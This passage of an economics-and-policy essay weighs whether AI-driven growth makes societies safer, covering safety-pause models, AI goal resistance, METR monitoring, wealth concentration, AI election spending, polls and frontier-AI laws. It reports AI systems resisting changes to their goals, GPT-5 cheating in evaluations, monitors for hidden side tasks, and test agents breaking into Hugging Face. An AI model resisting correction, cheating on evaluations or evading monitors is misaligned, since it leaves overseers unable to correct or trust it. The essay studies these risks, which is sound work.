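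In Gan's solution, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year while its AI stays at the starting level, where the hazard is low. It then follows the original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

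In Gan's central case, the risk would be 2 percent. It would be 8 percent if safety research were about 30 percent less productive than in that case. If research is more than about 43 percent less productive, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan describes these inputs as "judgments, not estimates". The most important is how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that reproduces a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which comes close to assuming the answer. The forecast is that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 40 percent if outside assessors had the power to cap risk, a regime Gan treats as a 12-month pause. The model therefore can't be evidence that such a pause would work, but it does show what follows if the forecasters are right or badly wrong. In the model, if safety research achieves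 nothing, a rule that slows development by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous AI model.

The model's contrast with the wealth effect holds despite these doubts. A society that became willing to pay 20 times as much for safety research might learn less than three times as fast. If so, getting rich sooner would be a poor substitute for starting the research sooner.

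### When nobody is left to respond

In all these cases, people still decide how much to spend on safety. Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if they don't. In one of their scenarios, an AI runs the economy and pursues goals that were fixed before anyone realized that growth was adding to the danger of extinction. The danger could come from new weapons, accumulating pollution, or people losing any purpose or influence in an automated world. The AI would keep raising consumption and spend nothing on protection. If it could correct its goals, it would notice the danger and spend money to reduce it, so the danger would rise and then fall, as it does under a human planner.

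In their notation, the hazard is then

m = m̃ × C^ε,

where m̃ and ε are positive constants. As consumption, C, grows, so does the hazard, and extinction is eventually certain. Growiec and Prettner also try two milder assumptions. In one, steady growth in consumption adds only a fixed amount to the hazard each year. In the other, the hazard levels off below a ceiling. Extinction is still certain in both, since the hazard never falls, but it may take much longer.

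This scenario doesn't require the AI to start with bad goals. Growiec and Prettner multiply the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, takes control and has the wrong goals, then add the chance that it starts with the right goals but can't correct them. If each of these is set at 50 percent, purely for illustration, the total chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is 19 percent, and a third of that comes from AI whose goals were right at first.

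There is little evidence that an AI's goals would stay fixed. Growiec and Prettner reason that an AI pursuing any goal would resist changes to it, because a change would make the original goal harder to achieve. They cite a 2024 study that observed such resistance in Claude, a model made by Anthropic. That is some reason for concern, but resistance in an experiment doesn't show that an AI running an economy would also resist changes to its goals.

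Their argument about growth is harder for the optimists to answer. The argument is that growth will take off fully only if AI also takes over management, politics and other high-level decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. If that is right, the 30 percent growth that brings safety so quickly under a human planner would be possible only if no human planner were in charge. A society that kept people in control would grow more slowly, and its delay in responding to danger would do less damage.

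### How fast AI is improving

Economic growth may be a poor measure of how fast the danger from AI is growing. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, measures models by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines this as how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 post on models' growing ability to do AI research, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

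The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. About 20 months later, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Those 20 months are less than half the time between London's great smog and the Clean Air Act, the fastest of the historical responses. If the trend continued for four years, time horizons would grow about 10,000-fold. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but if a government took four years to respond to today's models, the models in use by then would almost certainly be very different.

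A tenfold longer time horizon shows that one ability relevant to the danger is growing far faster than any economy. It does not mean that the danger itself has grown tenfold. The measure covers tasks with fairly clear goals, and a model could become much better at writing software without becoming much more likely to escape control.

Fast-growing danger is a problem for the wealth effect even if governments act quickly. Willingness to pay for safety depends on people's incomes, while the danger probably depends more on what AI can do. As of April 2026, Growiec and Prettner judged that AI's transformative effects on the economy were still to come. They also note that productivity can stagnate or even fall for a long time while companies reorganize around a new general-purpose technology. The most dangerous models could therefore arrive when people are hardly richer than they are now.

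A commenter in the 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised a similar problem of timing. The model's graphs cover centuries, but people who worry about AI are usually thinking about the next 20 to 100 years. Over a single century, faster growth seemed to increase the risk.

AI could also speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict that once AI automates AI research, progress that would take many years at the current rate will happen within months. If they are right, even a one-year lag in the response would be long.

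### Could AI speed up the response too?

The best reply is that the response lag could shrink. An AI that speeds up dangerous research might also speed up safety research, help people monitor other AI systems and make government quicker. In the lag calculation, the extra danger at each level of technology depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. If growth became 15 times as fast and the lag one-fifteenth as long, policy would be no further behind the technology than before, and faster growth would again be safer. Even a much smaller reduction in the lag could offset the added risk. With 30 percent growth, cutting the lag from ten years to about eight would bring cumulative risk down to the level of a society that grows by 2 percent and responds ten years late.

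People who do safety research support the reply, but there are no good measurements to back it up. Gan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with earlier ones. Amodei still wants to slow the growth of AI's capabilities to give that research another year or two. In Gan's scenario, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the minimum time to meet the ceiling from 17.2 months to 8.6.

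Pausing early for safety research can be better than building stronger AI first and letting it solve the problem. Gan tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario. The best time for a year-long safety pause was still the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger. Waiting helped only if half of the early knowledge also became useless as AI advanced. Even then, the best-timed pause left a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate one.

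The evidence is stronger for monitoring. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI review the model's reasoning, which people would have needed far longer to read. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. But METR added that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work.

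An AI monitor may have to improve along with the model it watches. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI worked on a task while another looked for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second task. How often the monitor noticed depended on the relative strength of the two models. A company could use its newest model as the monitor, but it would then have to trust a model it doesn't yet understand well.

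For lawmaking, the reply is supported more by argument than by evidence. AI could draft rules, summarize research and help inspectors check what companies report. But drafting was seldom the slow part of past responses. The lead industry controlled research on its product for four decades and then fought the limits in court, and a threatened AI company could use AI to do the same. Technology also doesn't bring election dates forward.

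Lawmakers could avoid part of the delay by passing a rule that tightens by itself. A fixed limit on the computing power used for AI research goes out of date as AI improves, but a ceiling on the hazard, like the one in Gan's scenario, doesn't need a new law each time, because companies have to slow down whenever their safety knowledge falls behind. Regulators would first need a reliable way to measure the hazard, which nobody has yet. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling would hold development back by 25 months instead of 12, and lawmakers would have to keep the rule in force all that time while a rival country caught up.

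## Who receives AI wealth and what influence it buys

The planner in the growth models owns the whole economy, so the planner becomes twice as rich when output doubles. Real voters own very unequal shares of the economy. If most of the income from AI goes to a small group, most people will have little more to spend on safety, and that group could use its money to influence the rules.

### Where the gains have gone so far

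AI has not yet made the American economy grow unusually fast. Output per hour in businesses outside farming grew 2.2 percent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the average since the 1940s.

Workers are getting a smaller share of that output. The labor share, the percentage that goes to workers as pay and benefits, was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which less than half of US income went to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Hourly pay after inflation was 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. Corporate profits, meanwhile, rose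 by 9 percent in three months, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

AI probably explains little of this decline in the labor share. Crosby puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Most of the fall came before companies began selling AI chatbots. GDN Online attributes it to weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently. But if the gains from AI are distributed like other recent gains, owners will get a disproportionate share.

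Wealth in the United States is very unequal, and stock ownership is even more so. Barr (2026), speaking as a Federal Reserve governor in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, said that the poorest half of American households hold less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59 percent. In recent Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth own close to 90 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds, and the poorest half own about 1 percent.

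The evidence on jobs is less alarming. Barr saw little sign by July 2026 that AI had displaced workers across the economy, though it may have made some occupations harder for young people to enter. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, also found no broad loss of jobs, but reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

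AI could narrow the gaps between workers. Barr describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with AI, and the quality of their work improved by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. But workers don't automatically get paid for producing more. Hiring Lab (2026) found that workers produced more throughout the first half of 2026 without a proportional gain in real pay.

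Barr also worries that a few companies could come to dominate AI, though he doesn't predict it. The companies with the most data and computing power can build the best models and then use those models to develop better ones.

### When the average doubles and the median barely moves

Imagine a town of 100 households. Ninety earn $70,000 a year and ten earn $370,000, so the average is $100,000. Each household would pay 1 percent of its income for protection from AI. AI then doubles the town's total income in one of two ways. In the first case, every household's income doubles. In the second, the 90 households get a 5 percent raise, and the rest of the increase goes to the other ten, who own the shares in AI companies. The table uses an income elasticity of 0.55, Masterman and Viscusi's estimate for affluent countries.

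| | Before AI | Everyone's income doubles | Most gains go to ten households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Median income | $70,000 | $140,000 | $73,500 |
| Median household's willingness to pay | $700 | $1,025 | $719 |
| Whole town's willingness to pay | $100,000 | $146,000 | $140,000 |

In the second case, the typical household would pay only $19 more a year than before. The town's total is still almost as high as in the first case, because the ten rich households would pay about $7,500 each. A planner who added up everyone's dollars would therefore want nearly as much extra safety, but an elected government that followed the typical voter would have almost no new reason to act.

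The rich households may also oppose safety rules, because they own the companies the rules would restrict. Suppose the rule that protects the town would take 1 percent of their new AI income, or about $9,700 each. They would oppose it, because each would pay only $7,500 for the protection. The town as a whole would still gain about $43,000, and the rule would win a vote by 90 to 10. But if the government weighs people's interests by their power, as in Torras and Boyce's model, the ten could block the rule once each of their dollars counted about three times as much as anyone else's.

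The result depends on how strong the wealth effect is. At an elasticity of 1.7, the top of Costa and Kahn's range, the rich households would pay about $33,000 each for protection and would want the rule themselves. The typical household would still pay only about $60 more than before.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In the United States, companies and rich people can spend unlimited amounts on elections through super PACs, political groups that may not coordinate their spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

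Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Public First figures go up to late October.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
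|---|---|---|
| Largest known individual donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic employees, about $3.2 million in total, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Supporting Republicans | 50 percent | 28 percent |
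| Supporting Democrats | 28 percent | 67 percent |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

These figures leave out a lot of money, because each network has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. CNBC (2026) reported that the two groups said they had raised more than $200 million combined by the end of June. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, on the condition that the group does not use it to influence elections.

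Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Fortune (2026), which included groups outside the two networks, put total spending at $19 million for him and $8 million against him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told both camps afterward that he would not take direction from either.

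The industry's most expensive attempt to win a competitive race in November also failed. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." By late October, the networks were already avoiding close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge took this as a sign that the networks knew the public had turned against AI.

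AI money won few close elections, but it may still influence the politicians who won. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, spent heavily in 2024, and the next year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted, though this doesn't prove the spending caused the law. The fear may be fading, since about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent in the 2026 elections went to candidates who lost.

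AI's owners could spend far more on politics than they have so far. Elon Musk, whose businesses include an AI developer, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans between July and October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). That is more than three times what all the AI super PACs spent, though nothing suggests that Musk's main purpose was to influence AI policy. If AI made its owners several times richer, they could afford such sums even more easily, while the typical household in the town would have hardly any more to give to the other side.

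### An economy that depends on the boom

Governments may avoid strict AI rules even if nobody lobbies them, because they need the growth that AI investment brings. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of American GDP in the first half of 2025, but 92 percent of its growth. The 92 percent figure overstates the country's dependence on AI, because companies imported much of the equipment and Furman thought that growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference without the boom. Still, a president who slowed AI development that year would have risked a much weaker economy. Rouhandeh (2026) writes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that the Trump administration had bet its economic platform on AI by 2026.

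Many savers depend on the boom too. At the end of 2025, seven big technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that follows the index had about $33,000 in those seven. If new safety rules cut their value by a fifth, she would lose about $6,600, roughly nine times what the typical household in the town would pay for protection each year. She might still favor the rules if she thought an AI disaster would cost her more.

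This dependence hasn't stopped people from rejecting AI investment near their homes. Stan reports that on the day of the midterms, voters turned down AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a community can refuse one building without endangering the national economy or anyone's retirement savings, while a government that wanted to slow all advanced AI development would have to consider both.

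### Would governments still need their citizens?

Ordinary people have some power over governments because governments need them to staff the army and the civil service, and to pay for both through taxes on their work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could end this dependence. If AI can do people's jobs more cheaply, companies and governments can get their income from AI instead. Spending on schools and health would then no longer produce more productive workers and higher taxes, so the people in charge would have less reason to fund it. Strikes would also achieve nothing if nobody needed the strikers' work.

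Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and culture serve people reasonably well partly because none of them can work without people. Competition could push each of them to gradually replace people with AI until people had lost most of their influence, without anyone planning it. Losses in one area could also cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to change the law. Drago and Laine mostly worry about the people who would control AI, but Kulveit and his colleagues think even those people might eventually lose control.

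If either argument is right, citizens could be rich and want a lot of safety but have no way to insist on it. Something like this is already true in Qatar, where foreigners do most of the work. Oil and gas have made Qatari citizens some of the richest people in the world, yet they have little say over their government.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes such arrangements. Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for income. He suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can spend more on police and soldiers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally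 become less democratic as they relied more on oil.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed that data in 2014 and found that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a lot whether the state gets the money directly. Most AI profits now go to private companies, and income and payroll taxes on individuals still provide roughly four-fifths of American federal revenue.

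Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil, and it still is one. In general, oil seems to have done more to keep autocrats in power than to destroy established democracies. That is somewhat reassuring, because outside China, most advanced AI companies are based in established democracies. But an oil-rich ruler still needs people to run the ministries and serve in the army and police. AI might eventually do those jobs too, so AI wealth may be more dangerous to democracy than oil wealth has been.

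### How AI could still increase demand for safety

Redistribution could restore much of the wealth effect. Suppose the town took a third of the ten rich households' gains and divided the money among the other 90. The typical household's income would rise to about $109,000, and it would pay about $895 a year for protection. That is $195 more than before AI, compared with $19 more if the rich kept all their gains. Governments already know how to make such payments, as Alaska has done since 1982 with a yearly dividend to residents from its oil fund.

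The payments would also give the 90 households a stake in AI profits. The rule that cost 1 percent of AI income would now cost each of them about $360 a year, so they would still support it. They would oppose a rule that cost 3 percent, even though it would have cost them nothing before. The ten rich households would have less AI income to lose, so they would hardly care about the 1 percent rule. Sharing the wealth therefore makes modest rules easier to pass but could make very expensive ones harder to pass.

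*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wealth tax and a basic income would be necessary if AI caused mass unemployment, but not enough, because companies would still compete for profit and speed at the expense of safety. It calls for society to treat AI as a commons and stop making economic growth the goal. This is almost the opposite of the optimists' advice and, like theirs, rests more on argument than on evidence.

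Some of the people getting rich from AI want stricter rules. Anthropic says governments should be able to slow or block the release of AI models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, including its own. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect the company of favoring policies that would help its business. Anthropic could sincerely want strict rules and also benefit from them, since a large company can usually meet them more easily than a new competitor can. But a movement that relies on an AI company and its employees for money may struggle to demand rules that would seriously hurt that company.

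People may also demand rules because AI makes them feel poorer or less secure. Recessions have tended to reduce concern about the climate, but someone who fears losing her job to AI may see regulating it as a way to protect her income. Sledge reports that anger about data centers and AI's threat to jobs was growing as the AI super PACs cut their spending.

This kind of demand doesn't depend on people getting richer, so it could arrive well before the wealth effect. But it may not lead to rules that make AI safer. A law that stopped companies from replacing call-center workers with AI would protect those workers' incomes, but it wouldn't require anyone to test whether a new AI model could escape human control.

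## What the public wants and what has been enacted

People can be angry about AI's effect on jobs without demanding AI safety, so pollsters have to ask about safety directly. Several did so in the United States in the autumn of 2026, and large majorities of respondents said they wanted slower development and independent safety standards, neither of which federal law requires.

### What Americans say they want

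The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research group NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too quickly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

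Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,202 adults taken in almost the same week, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent favored requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were against it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

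People can say yes to the survival question without being very afraid. Someone who thinks AI has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that it "could potentially" do so. In Jones's baseline case, it is best to spend nothing on reducing a risk of that size. Many respondents were also thinking of other dangers. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Some rules would help with both, but a public that mainly fears misuse might accept rules that do little to prevent loss of control.

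More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. The comparison included only surveys that had recruited people at random, not polls that anyone could sign up for. The size of the gap varied a lot, because many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. Few people were enthusiastic. In an October Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

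### Did concern follow income or events?

If rising incomes drive concern about AI, that concern should have grown slowly and steadily. Three pollsters have each repeated a question often enough to test this. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the share who think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives, and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's earlier results.

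| Percentage of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | 44 | 55 in March, 53 in September |

Pew's figure rose 14 points in one year and has hardly moved since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes a similar sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. American output per person grew by only about 2 percent in 2023. Even at an elasticity of 1.7, the top of Costa and Kahn's range, that growth would have raised Pew's figure from 38 percent to a little over 39. The comparison is rough, since the share of people who are worried isn't the same as willingness to pay, but the gap between 1 point and 14 is too large for that to matter. In Gallup's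 data, concern fell between 2023 and 2025 while the economy grew.

The rise in 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain. Most of it came before the most alarming events of 2026, so they can't be the main cause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after both events, slightly fewer people expected AI to harm them than in March. That question is about daily life, so fear of a catastrophe may still have grown. Quinnipiac's survival question has only one reading, taken after the events, which isn't enough to show whether that fear grew.

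Worry about jobs fits the timing better. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent between 2025 and 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 62 to 75 percent, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* also reports growing concern in this age group. Few of these young adults can have become rich from AI, so insecurity explains their concern better than the wealth effect does.

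The incidents and warnings seem to have had more effect on people in power. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to pace their most advanced work deliberately. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, but he now told state officials to draw up new proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

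### Are richer people more worried?

Comparisons between countries seem at first to support the wealth effect. In the 32 countries that Ipsos surveyed, people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in the high-income countries among the 37 that Pew surveyed. In another international poll, Americans and Canadians had the most negative views of AI's effect on society and Nigerians the most positive (GZERO Media, 2026).

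There are large exceptions, though. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, only 16 percent of people in South Korea, a rich country, were more concerned than excited about AI. In Brazil, about half of people were more concerned, similar to the United States. In a 2026 Gallup study of 37 countries, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three places: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, quotes a Gallup scientist who suggested that people already living with stress and worry may carry those feelings over to AI.

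Within countries, the pattern partly reverses. Pew found that people with less education, who tend to be poorer, were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a seven-country study by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), found that people with higher incomes were more likely to agree that AI needs regulation. But contrary to what the wealth effect predicts, people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs put safety ahead of innovation less strongly than other people did.

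One reason may be that better-off people already benefit more from AI. In the Ipsos survey, 70 percent of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54 percent of low-income workers.

Several other things differ between rich and poor countries and could produce the pattern without any wealth effect:

- People in richer countries have heard more about AI, according to Pew's 2025 survey, and nobody worries about a technology they have never heard of. In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it.
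- Rich countries have more of the office jobs that AI might do. Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses.
- Frequent users trust AI more and worry about it less. Gallup can't tell whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more.
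- Trust in government varies widely. Only 22 percent of Greeks trust their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

An AI boom would change most of these factors at once. People would hear more about AI, use it more and perhaps worry more about their jobs, so concern could rise or fall whatever happened to incomes. The American trend is better evidence of what happens as one country gets richer than the gap between Canada and Nigeria. In that trend, concern moves with events and job fears.

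### What happens when safety has a cost

People often support a rule until they learn what they would lose by it. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, tried to allow for this in June 2026 by giving 1,007 likely voters the arguments against regulation before asking them to choose. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The institute has an interest in finding strong support, and its choice of counterarguments could have affected the results. But voters also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66 percent to 21, so they weren't just picking the strictest option.

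Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one changed people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than proposals aimed at innovation, roughly 56 percent to 44. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

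This preference is clear but much milder than polls suggest. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81 percent of Americans said safety should come before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Part of the difference arises because two proposals with the same aim can appear in one pair, which pulls the average toward 50 percent. The preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the seven countries. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

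Sacchi and Buzzelli used a survey begun in 2024, covering 24,493 people in 11 rich countries, to test how demand for AI regulation responds to AI's economic effects. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. Respondents then received different scenarios for AI at work. They were most likely to want strict rules when AI destroyed jobs without raising companies' profits, and much less likely when it also created new jobs.

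This result is a problem for the optimists, because a boom that created plenty of good jobs would make people richer but might also make them less interested in regulating AI. Sacchi and Buzzelli asked about workplace AI, not extinction, so a prosperous public could worry less about workplace AI and still fear extinction. But politicians who passed AI laws because the public was angry about jobs would have less reason to pass more.

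None of these surveys asked people for money. Jones's cautious figure of 1 percent of American GDP comes to about $850 per person a year, and support at that price could be far below 86 percent. Delay could cost more. If AI were about to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave people about 7 percent poorer at every later date than without the delay. Someone who now consumes $40,000 a year would lose roughly $3,000 in the first year and more in later years. Respondents who accept standards "even if it slows down AI development" probably have not calculated this loss.

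### What governments have done

The table lists the main rules for developers of the most advanced AI as of early December 2026. The dates and duties for New York come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois mainly from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | When it applies | What developers must do | What backs it up |
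|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models; EU enforcement since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue; power to withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
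| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 |
| White House agreement | Announced September 2026 | Allow outside safety assessments and tighten internal controls | Nothing; it is voluntary |

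These governments acted fairly quickly by historical standards. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared and before any AI disaster. Britain took longer to pass its Clean Air Act after the Great Smog.

The American laws, however, are weaker than what people told pollsters they wanted. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each company writes its own safety framework, whereas 86 percent of Americans want independent standards. Illinois's audits come closer to this, but they start 18 months after the governor signed the law. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI models' time horizons would grow about 32-fold in those 18 months. Neither California nor New York requires a company to get official approval before it releases a model, and none of the three states limits the pace of development.

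The fines are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the EU can fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million. New York's legislature originally passed a maximum of $10 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down.

Congress has passed no comparable law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Overriding state laws was the least popular proposal the AI Policy Institute tested. On September 29, 2026, the day before Quinnipiac published its poll, Trump announced the White House agreement, under which AI companies would police themselves.

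The European Union has the strongest AI rules and has been loosening some of them. Sacchi and Buzzelli report that the AI Omnibus, a law in force since July 27, 2026, postpones several duties for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring and policing. The European Commission had proposed moving the main deadline from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models, so the delay matters more for workers and people dealing with the police than for the risk of losing control of AI.

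### A popular cause that few people vote on

AI safety is popular, but few Americans choose a candidate because of it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. The poll was for an organization launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom AI money helped to defeat, and the organization had reason to want AI to rank higher.

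A politician can lose votes by backing a popular rule if its opponents care more about it than its supporters do. Suppose 86 percent of voters support a safety standard and 9 percent oppose it. If 1 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who backs the standard gains 0.86 percent of the electorate and loses 0.9 percent. The super PAC money described in the last section makes backing it riskier.

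Voters who care about AI safety have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Many candidates from both parties ran against AI's expansion in the midterms, but according to Claims Journal the anger was largely about data centers, electricity prices and jobs. Opposition to a new data center nearby rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, and a candidate can satisfy those opponents by blocking construction without doing anything about AI safety.

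### Races between countries and companies

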